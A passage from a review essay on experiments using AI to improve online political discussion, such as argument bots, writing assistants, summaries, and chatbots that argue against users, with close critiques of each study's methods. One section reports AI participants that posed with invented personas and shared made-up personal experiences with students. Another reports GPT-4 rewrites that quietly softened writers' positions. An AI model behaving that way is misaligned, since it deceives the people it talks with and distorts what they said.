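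The suggestion is more polite and mentions both sides, but it leaves out Joan's two reasons and her proposal. A DQI coder wouldn't score it, because it no longer contains a demand. If Joan accepted enough suggestions like this, she would learn to treat a firm position as a fault and to mention objections instead of answering them.

Such a tool could mislead researchers too. If they judged Joan's position from her comment, they would record that she had become more moderate, although only her text had changed.

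Most people in the experiment also favoured the dialectical comments, so the tool would exaggerate an existing preference. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may have different preferences. But before using any model to teach people to write, designers would need to compare its preferences with those of the people who will read the comments.

### Highlighting comments on adhocracy+

A tool can instead base its standard of quality on readers' judgments, as AQuA partly does. AQuA's emphasis on solutions and justification is closer to the reasons people gave in the experiment by Shahid and colleagues.

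Behrendt and colleagues added two modules to adhocracy+, an open-source platform for public participation. Both work with comments that have already been posted, so neither criticises drafts. One uses AQuA to place up to three high-scoring comments at the top of the discussion and highlight them in green, in the hope that other users will follow their example. The other shows users a comment from the opposite side and invites them to reply. It relies on a model that correctly identified the side of 74 percent of test comments, so users will sometimes get a comment from their own side.

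Behrendt and colleagues tested the modules in a field experiment in July 2024. For ten days, 1,356 people in Germany discussed either euthanasia or restrictions on alcohol sales. Some groups had one of the modules and some had no AI. In other groups, the platform highlighted three comments at random or suggested random comments to reply to. These random versions are especially useful controls because, if people respond just as well to randomly highlighted comments, then the highlighting itself motivates them and the quality scores add nothing.

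The experiment compared how much people took part and how they rated the platform and the discussion, including whether comments contained arguments. These ratings are less reliable for the AQuA module because a comment may look better argued when the platform has labelled it a "top comment". Readers who saw the same comments without the labels could judge them more fairly.

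## AI help during a live discussion

An AI that works during a discussion can affect what everyone reads, unlike reflection beforehand or feedback on a draft, which happen in private. It can post its own messages or change the messages that people send each other. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested ArgumentBot, which posts arguments that a group has not raised.

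### Posting the arguments nobody has raised

The bot works from a prepared list of arguments. To build the list for a discussion of whether healthcare should use AI, Vuk and colleagues surveyed 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into distinct arguments, such as faster drug development, job losses and the risk to patients' privacy. Two, five and eight minutes into the discussion, a language model checks which arguments nobody has mentioned and picks one at random. The bot posts it as a question that begins "Have you considered", adds a sentence of explanation, and does not ask anyone to reply.

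Vuk and colleagues ran two preregistered trials with people in the UK, one with 1,786 participants in July 2024 and one with 2,611 that December. Groups of four or five discussed the question by text for ten minutes. Some groups had the bot, which appeared as "Alex" with various labels, and others had no bot. GPT-4o then counted how many of the listed arguments the participants mentioned, leaving out the bot's messages.

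| How the bot appeared | Distinct arguments per group, July | Distinct arguments per group, December |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| "Alex" | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| "Alex (Moderator)" | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| "Alex (AI Participant)" | not tested | 16.4 |
| "Alex (AI Moderator)" | not tested | 16.6 |

Groups with the bot mentioned between 5 and 13 percent more arguments than groups without it. The moderator versions were the most dependable, with gains of 8 to 13 percent. When Vuk and colleagues counted the arguments each participant mentioned, the version named only "Alex" had a significant effect in July but not in December, and the "AI Participant" version had no significant effect. The moderators' messages also had an orange background, so people may have noticed the colour more than the role.

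The moderator's estimated effect per participant was about a third smaller when people were told it was an AI (0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.23). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to distinguish a loss of that size from no loss. This matters because the EU's AI Act will require many platforms to tell people when a moderator is an AI.

The whole increase could come from people responding to the bot. Groups with the bot mentioned at most two more arguments than groups without it, and the bot had posted three. Anyone who answered one of its messages could get credit for the argument in it. To find out whether the bot also led people to think of other arguments, researchers could exclude those three from the count. For a fair comparison, they would also have to exclude three missing arguments, picked in the same way, from the count for each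 group without a bot.

Two published excerpts show how differently groups can react. In one, the moderator suggested that AI could spot rare symptoms. A participant agreed and added that it could replace a nurse in detecting problems, and someone else then asked about unemployment among nurses. In the other, plain "Alex" raised the difficulty of fitting AI into existing healthcare systems while people were talking about jobs, and nobody in the excerpt pursued the point.

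### Why a wider range is not a better argument

The number of arguments in a group discussion, as in a single comment, can rise without anyone explaining anything. If a similar bot asked Joan and Omar about tourism, Omar could raise the count by typing, "True, tourists would like it." If they instead spent the ten minutes working out whether spending the fare money on extra buses would do more good, they would test one argument thoroughly but have a lower count.

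The list adds to the problem because some of its entries overlap. It has separate entries for the speed and timeliness of diagnosis, and for diagnoses that are hard to interpret and AI that lacks transparency, so one remark could count twice. A good argument that none of the experts had thought of would not count. Vuk and colleagues also did not score how well people justified their claims, so their trials show that the bot broadened discussions but not whether it improved them.

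Participants noticed more new arguments with the bot present, but they did not rate the range of viewpoints as wider. In December, people in all four bot conditions rated the chance to contribute as less equal, by 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations. In three of the four, they also rated the discussion as less representative. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's messages interrupted an already short discussion and that its expert list left out fringe opinions. Both explanations are plausible, since a randomly picked argument will often be unrelated to what people are discussing.

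Vuk and colleagues also conclude that the bot did not make participation more balanced, but their measure could hardly have shown a change. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average. These ratios average 1 in any group, whether one member writes nearly everything or all five write equally, so the difference in averages between conditions will be close to zero whatever the bot does.

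A newer experiment provides some evidence that an AI can draw out people's own ideas. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 students write in nine discussion threads over four days, with or without AI participants. They measured how similar in meaning the students' comments were to each other, excluding the AI's comments. Average similarity was 0.40 without AI and about 0.30 with it, so the students' comments covered a wider range with AI, but comments also become less similar when people go off topic. Because students in a thread read and answer each other, nine threads also provide much less evidence than 221 independent people would.

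The share of students who got no reply fell from 63 percent to 27 percent with ordinary AI participants, and to 21 percent with AI participants that had invented personas. Replies from the AI participants themselves could account for much of this drop. The ones with personas often shared made-up personal experiences. A student might welcome such a reply but still feel cheated after learning that an AI wrote it.

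### Longer comments that people liked less

AI can also help people write during a discussion. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) compared four such tools in an experiment with 680 Americans. Groups of five spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income. Everyone in a group had the same tool, or none. The last two columns compare each tool with no AI.

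| Tool | Participants who used it | Informativeness and quality of others' comments | Ratings of replies to one's own comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an AI assistant | 94.4% | Lower | Lower |
| AI-written conversation starters | 71.7% | Lower | Lower |
| Feedback on drafts | 74.8% | No clear difference | Lower |
| Suggested replies | 64.3% | No clear difference | Slightly higher |

All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, for example, the average comment was 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 without AI. But all four also led to more dislikes, and none clearly improved the discussion for both writers and readers. Conversation starters spread participation more evenly but made the discussion less pleasant to read.

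It is unclear whether the comments were worse, because the ratings came from participants, many of whom suspected others of using AI. On average, participants suspected about 14 percent of the others in groups without a tool and 38 to 44 percent in groups with one. Someone who thinks a machine wrote a comment may rate it lower even if the argument is sound. Only 13 to 16 percent of comments in the chat condition shared text with the assistant's answers, so direct copying probably explains little of the drop. Independent raters who did not know which condition each comment came from could separate the effects of bad arguments and suspicion.

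People used the feedback tool more seriously when the topic was weightier. When discussing cats and dogs, they left their drafts unchanged after 42 percent of uses. When discussing basic income, their most common revision was to the argument itself, though only in 17 percent of cases.

The suggested replies may have got the best reception by avoiding disagreement. The tool offered agreeing, neutral and disagreeing replies, and people picked an agreeing one 49 percent of the time and a disagreeing one 21 percent of the time. We can't tell whether the tool suppressed objections without knowing how often the same people would have disagreed on their own. If it did, it would make discussions friendlier by removing the objections that Mercier and Sperber think reasoning needs.

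### Summaries and the cost of saving people time

Summaries seem to produce the opposite trade-off, improving comments but reducing activity. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two preregistered experiments on simulated social media. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, with no systematic increase in toxicity or negative emotion. They also engaged less with the conversation threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summaries.

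The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which determines whether the trade-off is worthwhile. A forum might accept losing one commenter in twenty for a clear improvement in quality, but probably not one in three.

The two effects could also be connected. Suppose ten people would comment on a thread without a summary, and five of the comments would score 2 for quality and five would score 4, for an average of 3. If three of the low scorers are satisfied by the summary and don't comment, the average rises to about 3.4, although nobody has written a better comment. An experiment that required everyone to comment would avoid this problem, but it could not measure how many people a summary discourages from commenting.

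The similarity between comments and summaries suggests that people partly respond to the summary instead of to each other. This may help a newcomer who would otherwise repeat a point from 200 comments earlier. It also gives the model a lot of influence over which points people discuss, and they may stop discussing an argument that the summary omits. The effect on readers also depends on the summary's form. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 144 people, found that showing what percentage of commenters agreed made people conform more to the majority, while written summaries made polarised threads look balanced.

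### Courtesy in the gun-policy chats

If an AI helps only one person in a discussion, the others benefit only if they respond to the improved messages. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In October 2022, they paired 1,574 Americans for online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person regularly saw three alternative wordings before sending a message. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could send or edit any of these, or keep the original.

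People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and their partners benefited most. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher and were 2.5 points more willing to respect and listen to political opponents. That increase in willingness was about 6 points in conversations with all four suggestions. The people who received the suggestions also became more willing to respect opponents, but did not rate the conversation any higher. Opinions on gun policy changed no more than in chats without AI.

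This experiment tests tone, not reasoning, because Argyle and colleagues designed the tool to leave the policy content unchanged. Suppose Joan's draft to Omar reads, "More buses won't help people who can't pay." A tool like this might suggest, "I can see why you want more frequent buses, but they won't help people who can't pay." Omar will probably prefer the second version, but Joan's reason is the same. She also hasn't had to work out why Omar wants more buses, because the software wrote the acknowledgment for her.

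Argyle and colleagues tested whether the rewording preserved the content by sorting messages into topics, such as background checks and school safety, and found the same mix before and after. This test is coarse because a message about background checks stays in its category even if the new wording weakens the writer's position, as GPT-4's rewrites did to some comments in the experiment by Shahid and colleagues.

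### Does a better comment get a better reply?

In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, University of Copenhagen researchers Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) separated tone from other features of an argument. They asked Americans and Britons to write what they thought about a political issue that mattered to them, and why. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument, which participants saw as a reply from a fictitious social media user. The researchers randomly varied whether the counterargument was respectful or mocking, whether it offered evidence or only emotion, whether it was open to compromise, and whether its supposed author named a party. Participants wrote responses, and human coders scored 3,303 of them.

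A response counted as high-quality if it contained no disrespect or partisan attack and either clearly linked a reason to a position or showed willingness to compromise. Being respectful in the counterargument raised the chance of such a response by 9 percentage points, including evidence by 6, showing openness to compromise by 5, and leaving out party labels by 4 to 5. In a statistical model fitted to all the responses, combining all four features raised the chance from 24 to 47 percent.

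The direct comparison is a little less impressive. Of the 148 people who got the counterargument with all the unfavourable features, 29 percent wrote a high-quality response, compared with 47 percent of the 151 who got the best version. These figures give a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 29 percentage points for the difference, so the true effect could be modest or very large but is unlikely to be zero.

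The experiment shows that people respond better to counterarguments that give a reason than to emotional ones, which expressed anger or sadness and gave no reason for disagreeing. It doesn't show that they respond better to a strong reason than to a weak one. The definition of a high-quality response is also broad, since "I see it differently, but I'm sure we could meet in the middle" would qualify even though it contains no argument.

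Evidence and openness to compromise helped about as much in mocking counterarguments as in respectful ones. However, participants judged the mocking arguments to be weaker and their author to be less well informed.

Respect and evidence also made participants more open to other views on the issue. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues measured this by asking whether there are valid reasons to disagree, and whether people on the other side are less intelligent or don't know what they are talking about. These questions measure something closer to respect for opponents than to willingness to revise one's own view. Neither participants' positions nor their certainty changed, which is not surprising after one exchange about an issue they had each chosen and cared about.

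Everyone in the survey was also asked to respond, whereas people on a real forum can ignore a comment or answer with a joke. GPT-4 wrote the counterarguments from scratch, so the experiment shows what good comments could achieve, but not that a tool can get people to write them.

### Feedback that asks for humility

In an experiment published in 2026 as *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues analysed 355 Americans who discussed abortion, climate change or immigration on a simulated version of Reddit. The other participants were bots, which behaved humbly, neutrally or arrogantly depending on the condition. For half the human participants, GPT-4.1 checked each draft comment. If it classed the draft as humble, the comment was posted immediately. Otherwise, the person saw advice and a suggested rewrite, and could then post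 the original, the rewrite or something in between.

The feedback raised the humility of people's posts by 0.25 on a scale from −1 (arrogant) to 1 (humble), equivalent to one in four neutral posts becoming humble. People also wrote more humbly when facing humble bots than neutral ones, and more arrogantly when facing arrogant bots. This fits the Copenhagen result that people tend to answer in kind. D'Alonzo and colleagues found a similar pattern on the real Reddit, where the odds that a comment was humble were about 46 percent higher in humbler political forums, even after they accounted for who wrote it.

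The scores may reflect the feedback more than the people who received it. Participants could post the AI's rewrite, and the GPT-4.1 classifier that decided which drafts needed work also scored the final posts. People's ratings of their own intellectual humility did not change with the feedback. The DeepMind experiment also used one model both to guide participants and to judge their messages, but its participants wrote every scored message themselves.

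The classifier's standard is also quite easy to meet. One sign of humility in its instructions is stating a view as one's own without contempt, for example by adding "in my opinion". This sign appeared 54 times in the 359 Reddit posts that D'Alonzo and colleagues labelled by hand, while recognising the limits of one's knowledge, which is much closer to what intellectual humility means, appeared 8 times. A tool could therefore raise the score considerably by teaching people to add phrases like "I think".

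Unlike the summaries, the feedback did not reduce activity. Participants had to post at least four comments, and in every condition they averaged more than six. But the analysis left out anyone who posted fewer than four, so it would miss people who gave up early because the feedback annoyed them. Similar numbers remained with and without feedback (175 and 180), which suggests that few people quit for that reason. Participants knew they were talking to bots, and they may have found it easier to accept correction because no human opponent would see them back down.

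## Chatbots that argue against the user

An AI opponent lets people argue in private. Designers can have the chatbot argue against the user's opinion while she defends it, or have the user play devil's advocate against her own opinion. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a preregistered experiment with 527 American Democrats and Republicans.

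### Who makes the opposing case

Of these participants, 469 talked to GPT-5.1. They imagined being at a party where an outspoken acquaintance, played by the AI, took a side on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling, and they had to take the other side. Some defended their own view and others argued against it. The AI either debated to win or discussed the issue to find common ground. The median conversation lasted 16 minutes. The remaining 58 people wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view.

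If Joan had taken part and the issue had been free buses, this is where the arguments would have come from:

| Joan's task | Arguments against free buses | Arguments for free buses |
|---|---|---|
| Defend her own view to the AI | AI | Joan |
| Play devil's advocate with the AI | Joan | AI |
| Write an essay for her own view | Nobody | Joan |
| Write an essay against her own view | Joan | Nobody |

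In earlier classroom experiments, students who argued against their own side became less polarized, and Zhu and colleagues expected the same from their devil's advocates. This was reasonable because research on persuasion suggests that arguments people think of themselves change their attitudes more, and for longer, than arguments they hear from others. Right after the conversation, however, the results were the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

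The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Zhu and colleagues measured it for each issue by asking participants what they thought of people who agreed and disagreed with them. They also measured how well participants felt they understood the other side's perspective, which they call cognitive empathy. The table gives differences as Cohen's d, with an asterisk where p was below 0.05. Positive figures favour the first option in each row.

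| Comparison | Drop in affective polarization | Shift towards the other side's position | Empathy in the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending one's own view or devil's advocacy, both with AI | 0.21* | 0.20* | Higher, but p = 0.053 |
| Defending one's own view, with AI or in an essay | 0.33 (p = 0.058) | 0.43* | 0.74* |
| Devil's advocacy, with AI or in an essay | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.53* |

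The pattern makes sense given who supplied the arguments. People who defended their own view had to listen to the AI's case against it, which is the check that Mercier and Sperber think solitary reasoning lacks. Devil's advocates produced the opposing arguments themselves, but a fluent AI then answered each one in defence of what they actually believed. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this reassured them and discouraged them from reconsidering. People who wrote an essay against their own view did not get that reassurance.

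It is also hard to get people to play devil's advocate. Zhu and colleagues found that 17.3 percent of those assigned to do so with the AI never argued against their own view. They kept these people in the main analysis, which probably made devil's advocacy look less effective than it is for people who try it. That lower estimate may still be more useful, because a city that asked its residents to argue against themselves would meet the same refusals.

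Among devil's advocates, affective polarization fell more after a friendly discussion with the AI than after a debate with it (d = 0.26), perhaps because a debating AI makes the most forceful case for the opinion they already hold. The two styles worked about equally well for people defending their own view. Some participants could also earn an extra £1 by changing the AI's position or pointing out something it had overlooked. The offer did not reduce affective polarization, although devil's advocates who received it reported somewhat more empathy (d = 0.28).

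The comparisons with essays are much less reliable than those between kinds of AI conversation, because only 58 people wrote essays, split between two tasks. The p-value for the empathy gap of 0.53 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.99, so the true gap could be trivial or very large. Zhu and colleagues also did not adjust their p-values for the number of tests they ran. Because the essay was a solitary task, any advantage of the AI might come from having a conversation at all, and a person who argued back would have been a better comparison.

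When Zhu and colleagues pooled all the AI conversations and compared them with all the essays, the AI did not significantly reduce affective polarization or increase empathy. The pooled empathy figure averages a benefit for one task with a harm for the other, so it is a poor measure of either effect. Still, the pooled results don't support the idea that arguing with an AI is good for people whatever the format. Defending one's own view to the AI was otherwise the best format, but people who did so ended up with less support for democratic norms than people who defended their view in an essay (d = 0.35). That may be partly a quirk of the scale, since 44 percent of the initial answers were already at the maximum and could not rise.

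### Fourteen days later

Zhu and colleagues invited participants back after 14 days to do the same task on a new issue, such as the war in Ukraine or expanding the Supreme Court, and 350 completed the second session. By then, people who had defended their own view were back to being at least as polarized as before the first session. But the second session asked about opponents on the new issue. If Joan had warmed to people who oppose free buses, her answers about people who oppose new housing would not show it. The experiment therefore shows that the warmth did not spread to opponents in general, but it does not show whether people stayed warmer towards their original opponents.

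The devil's advocates, by contrast, showed no significant change during the first session in their general tendency to take other people's perspectives, which Zhu and colleagues measured separately from empathy in the moment. Between the end of that session and the start of the next, this tendency rose by 0.58 points on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 28 (d = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues compare this to a "sleeper effect". On this account, the AI's defence of the participants' real opinion at first outweighed their own counterarguments, but they forgot the AI's points sooner than the ones they had worked out for themselves.

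The evidence for this idea is thin. The analysis was exploratory and outside the preregistered plan. The rise was larger than among people who had written an essay against their own view, but only ten of them were available for comparison, so we don't really know how much scores would have changed without an AI. A third of participants also dropped out between sessions, and those who came back may have been the ones who found the exercise interesting. From the first measurement to the last, the devil's advocates' scores did not change significantly.

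### From a chatbot to a person

Practice arguing with a chatbot is more useful if it carries over to arguments with people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The GPT-3.5 chatbot opposed whatever the student said, reinforced it, or gave one argument on each side. The person was a research assistant who disagreed with every student for about ten minutes, using scripted arguments, and gradually moved towards a consensus.

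| Chatbot | Changed position after the chatbot | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | Replies to the person that expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 59% (16 of 27) | 4.56 | 31% |
| Balanced | 31% (9 of 29) | 5.49 | 39% |
| Reinforcing | 33% (9 of 27) | 5.17 | 49% |

Users changed their positions most often with the opposing chatbot, but trusted it least. Its lead in changed positions is less certain than it appears. A summary of the findings lists the lead as significant over both other chatbots, but the analysis found a significant difference only from the balanced one. Recalculating from the counts gives p = 0.03 for that comparison and p = 0.06 for the other. With three chatbots to compare, neither result would meet the stricter significance threshold that Song and colleagues applied to their results on language.

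A third of the students changed position after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. Moving from "I agree" to "I'm not sure" counted as a change, and many students probably had no settled view beforehand on such a broad question about growth and the environment. The opposing chatbot's effect is better measured by the extra 26 to 28 percentage points than by the full 59 percent.

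Song and colleagues describe the greater change as "enhanced openness to revising one's initial stance." The change could equally reflect persuasion or deference to a chatbot that seemed to know more about economics.

The chatbot that changed participants' views most was the one they trusted least, which is some evidence that they weren't simply deferring to it. Several students also praised its reasoning. However, few participants would have considered themselves experts on the topic, as Song and colleagues point out, so a chatbot with a ready supply of arguments could seem authoritative even to someone who found it pushy. The chatbot was also inconsistent because it was instructed to oppose the student, and one student complained that it had switched to her side when she questioned it.

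There was no sign in the later conversation that the opposing chatbot had made students more open-minded in general. Agreeing with the next person might have been one such sign, but students who had talked to the opposing chatbot expressed agreement 31 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those who had talked to the reinforcing one. This difference isn't decisive, because saying "good point" may be politeness, and the students may simply have copied the style of the chatbot they had just left. The analysis also treated 502 exchanges from 83 people as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

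A measure of understanding that does not depend on students changing sides would help. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 1,200 people in Britain to give reasons for and against their own position on a divisive topic, and had people from the other side rate the results. Participants passed if their opponents agreed with these versions of the opposing case at least as much as with arguments from their own side. If students who had used the opposing chatbot passed this test more often, including those who kept their original opinion, that would be much better evidence that the chatbot had improved their understanding and not just changed their minds.

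### Tone and substance

An AI can also argue against people's views without being pushy. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested how much the manner of an argument matters in two preregistered experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants gave their positions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, and explained their most extreme position. GPT-4o-mini then argued against that position in a conversation in which they sent at least six messages.

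One version of the chatbot was blunt and avoided any phrase that might signal openness. Another hedged its claims, acknowledged the user's points and asked questions to understand them better. The first experiment also included a version that was polite and receptive but did not ask these questions. A control group had a pleasant chat with the AI about firefighters.

Across the two experiments, positions became less extreme after a chat with either the blunt or the listening chatbot than after the chat about firefighters (d = 0.28 and 0.27). The difference was only about 0.3 points on a measure of distance from the midpoint that goes up to 5, and the first experiment on its own found no significant differences between its groups. The two styles had almost the same effect, and a single counterargument did not change positions at all in the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, so the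 length of the exchange may have mattered more than its tone.

The chatbot's tone did affect how people felt about their opponents. On a scale from cold to warm, people who had talked to the listening chatbot warmed more towards those who disagreed with them than people who had talked to the blunt one (d = 0.55) or who had talked about firefighters instead of politics (d = 0.23). The blunt chatbot did worse on this scale than the firefighter conversation. It did no worse when participants rated opponents on traits such as selfishness and intelligence, so the evidence that it did harm is mixed.

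The listening style also raised intellectual humility about the issue (d = 0.26) and made people more willing than the blunt style did to talk to a person who disagreed with them (d = 0.29). It had a far larger effect on their willingness to talk to the same AI again (d = 1.35). People may therefore have learned more about how pleasant this chatbot was than about talking to human opponents.

Hruschka and Appel argue that the increase in humility helped make positions less extreme. They did estimate such an effect in their statistical model, but it was tiny, at 0.04 points. The blunt chatbot also softened positions just as much without the listening style's advantage in humility, so humility can't have been necessary. In addition, the humility questions asked people directly how open they were to new information about the issue. After several minutes with a chatbot that kept displaying openness,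 people may have felt they ought to claim some too.

The change in people's manners was similarly limited. Participants answered the receptive chatbot in more receptive language, but the difference between the groups disappeared in the second experiment when they replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. Song's students did carry a chatbot's agreeable style into their next conversation, but it was on the same topic.

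Zhu and colleagues did not find that tone mattered for people defending their own view. Affective polarization fell about as much after debates as after discussions. One possible reason is that even their debating AI ended by commenting on the merits of the user's arguments, which the blunt chatbot's instructions ruled out.

### Are people less defensive towards an AI?

Some direct evidence suggests that people will hear out an AI when they would dismiss a person. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025, *Receptive to AI*) ran four preregistered studies in which 2,116 people each read a message arguing against their view on healthcare, vaccines or guns. Everyone in a study read the same text, but some believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from a human. Readers thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than the human source, even when that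 source was a healthcare expert.

In the two later studies, they were also more receptive to the AI's message, and in the study on guns they felt warmer towards the other side (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). In Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala explains that people stop listening to a human opponent because they assume the person is uninformed, biased and trying to win. An AI has no obvious side and no pride at stake.

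The choice of human sources may exaggerate the AI's advantage. The AI was compared with a social media influencer on vaccines and an advocacy group on guns, and many people would be wary of either. Lu and colleagues also tested written messages rather than conversations, and some of the AIs they named, such as Google's Bard, are no longer available.

More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived...*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. When participants knew it was an AI, their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100. When they believed it was human, the drop was nearly twice as large. They also rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues would predict.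 The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have removed the most suspicious participants from only one side of the comparison. But those 87 resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, so their exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Ballot and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues, on conspiracy theories in general, in which the label made no difference, and suggest that people have since become warier of AI, especially on matters of health. In *Can AI-attributed news challenge partisan news selection*, 2,011 Americans judged news from an AI as harshly as news from the other political side. An AI's reputation for neutrality is also easy to damage. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a short message hinting that ChatGPT favoured the other party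 made it 28 percent less effective at correcting people's beliefs.

People seem more willing to start an argument with an AI than with a human. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) offered 608 American partisans a choice between discussing immigration with someone from the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death. They adjusted the length of the reflection until each person found the two options equally unpleasant, then made people do what they had picked last. Participants found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, and three minutes with an AI playing the opponent as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes. The AI conversation was still unpleasant, but less so, which matters because a tool can't help people who avoid it.

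### What counterarguments add to questions

A counterargument can tell the user something she doesn't know, including what her opponents actually think, while a question can only get her to search what she already knows or believes. If a chatbot asks Joan why anyone would oppose free buses, she may decide that opponents don't care about the poor, and a polite follow-up question might not change her mind. If it argues instead that fares pay for evening services, she has to deal with a reason she would never have attributed to them.

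Lira Luttges and colleagues found that Democrats in one study thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. Asking these Democrats to imagine a Republican's point of view might only have led them to reason carefully from this mistaken belief. After ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican, their estimates were considerably more accurate. In a separate experiment, Democrats who had talked to such a chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had debated cats versus dogs with an AI.

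This depends on the AI portraying the other side more accurately than the user already does. The chatbot's Republican was less keen on green products than real Republicans were (3.08 versus 3.73 on a five-point scale). It still helped because Democrats' guesses were further off. Republicans began with a more accurate picture of Democrats and gained much less. An exaggerated opponent could worsen the understanding of a user who already knows the other side well. The participants were also trying to learn what the other side thought, so the result may not hold for users who are trying to win the argument.

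Supplied arguments also seem to be better at shifting positions. In Zhu's results, people shifted more when the AI argued against their view than when they had to argue against it themselves. Much of the persuasive effect comes from the facts in the arguments. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* describes election experiments in Canada and Poland in which chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when researchers barred them from using facts and evidence.

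A chatbot may not need to argue against users to make them humbler. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, used Socratic questions about the limits of one's knowledge and did not argue against anyone's political views. In Hruschka and Appel's first experiment, the receptive chatbot that did not ask extra questions made people no warmer towards their opponents than the chat about firefighters did. The listening chatbot's questions may therefore have contributed more to its success than its courtesy did. Hruschka and Appel could not test this properly because they dropped the version without extra questions from their second experiment.

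None of these experiments compared a chatbot that only asks questions with one that only argues, on the same political issue and for the same length of time. That comparison matters because the two could teach different habits. After arguing with an AI, Joan knows the objection about evening services and may answer it well the next time somebody raises it, but it won't help her when the city turns to housing. For that, she would need to have learned to look for objections herself, and a chatbot that always supplies them gives her little practice.

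## How long the effects last

A habit of looking for objections is most useful when people no longer have the chatbot, but few experiments have followed up with people after the day they used one. Those that have differ in what they measure, because several kinds of effects could last.

| What could last | What it would mean for Joan | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stance | A month later, she still holds the softer view of free buses that she left with | Yes, mostly after an AI tried to persuade people |
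| A general disposition | She is readier to doubt herself on any issue | Yes, by questionnaire, for two weeks |
| A skill used without the tool | She answers objections better in a discussion where she has no help | In students' writing, but not in deliberation |
| An effect under repeated use | Her tenth session helps her as much as her first | Hardly at all |

One effect can last without the others. Joan might gradually return to her original view of free buses but still ask herself what an opponent would say. Or she might hold her softer view for years because she never thinks about buses again.

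### A 12-minute lesson in humility

Psychologists generally treat intellectual humility as a stable trait. Neither a five-week philosophy course nor a week-long philosophy camp measurably raised it. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten tried to raise it with a 12-minute conversation.

The researchers recruited 400 Americans on Prolific. Half talked to GPT-4.1 in three four-minute stages. The stages followed Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from remembering an idea to creating something with it. Participants first explained intellectual humility in their own words. They then applied it to scenarios and analysed their responses. Finally, they came up with situations in which humility helps or its absence causes trouble. In each message of 20 to 40 words, the chatbot built on the person's last answer and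 asked one open question.

> In this invented example, Joan has reached the last stage. She describes a meeting where she insisted that free buses would pay for themselves. The chatbot replies that she may have been more certain than her knowledge justified, and asks what evidence would have made her reconsider. She says figures from a city that had tried free buses would have been enough.

The other half talked to the same model for the same length of time about healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone rated six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong," from 1 to 7 before the conversation, straight after it, and 14 days later.

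| Change since the start | Humility dialogue | Unrelated chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | +0.26 | +0.07 | 0.19 |
| 14 days later | +0.14 | −0.05 | 0.19 |

The difference straight after the conversation was a Hedges' g of 0.46 (Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size). The advantage in points was just as large two weeks later, which makes this the best evidence so far that a Socratic chatbot can have a lasting effect.

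Ratings fell by about 0.12 points in both groups between the two tests, so people who had the humility dialogue kept only a little over half of their own gain. The comparison between groups is still the right one to use, because a drop that also occurred after chats about firefighters probably has nothing to do with the lesson. The dialogue's advantage over those chats stayed about the same, but the estimate of that change is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 0.09, so the dialogue could have lost almost half its effect.

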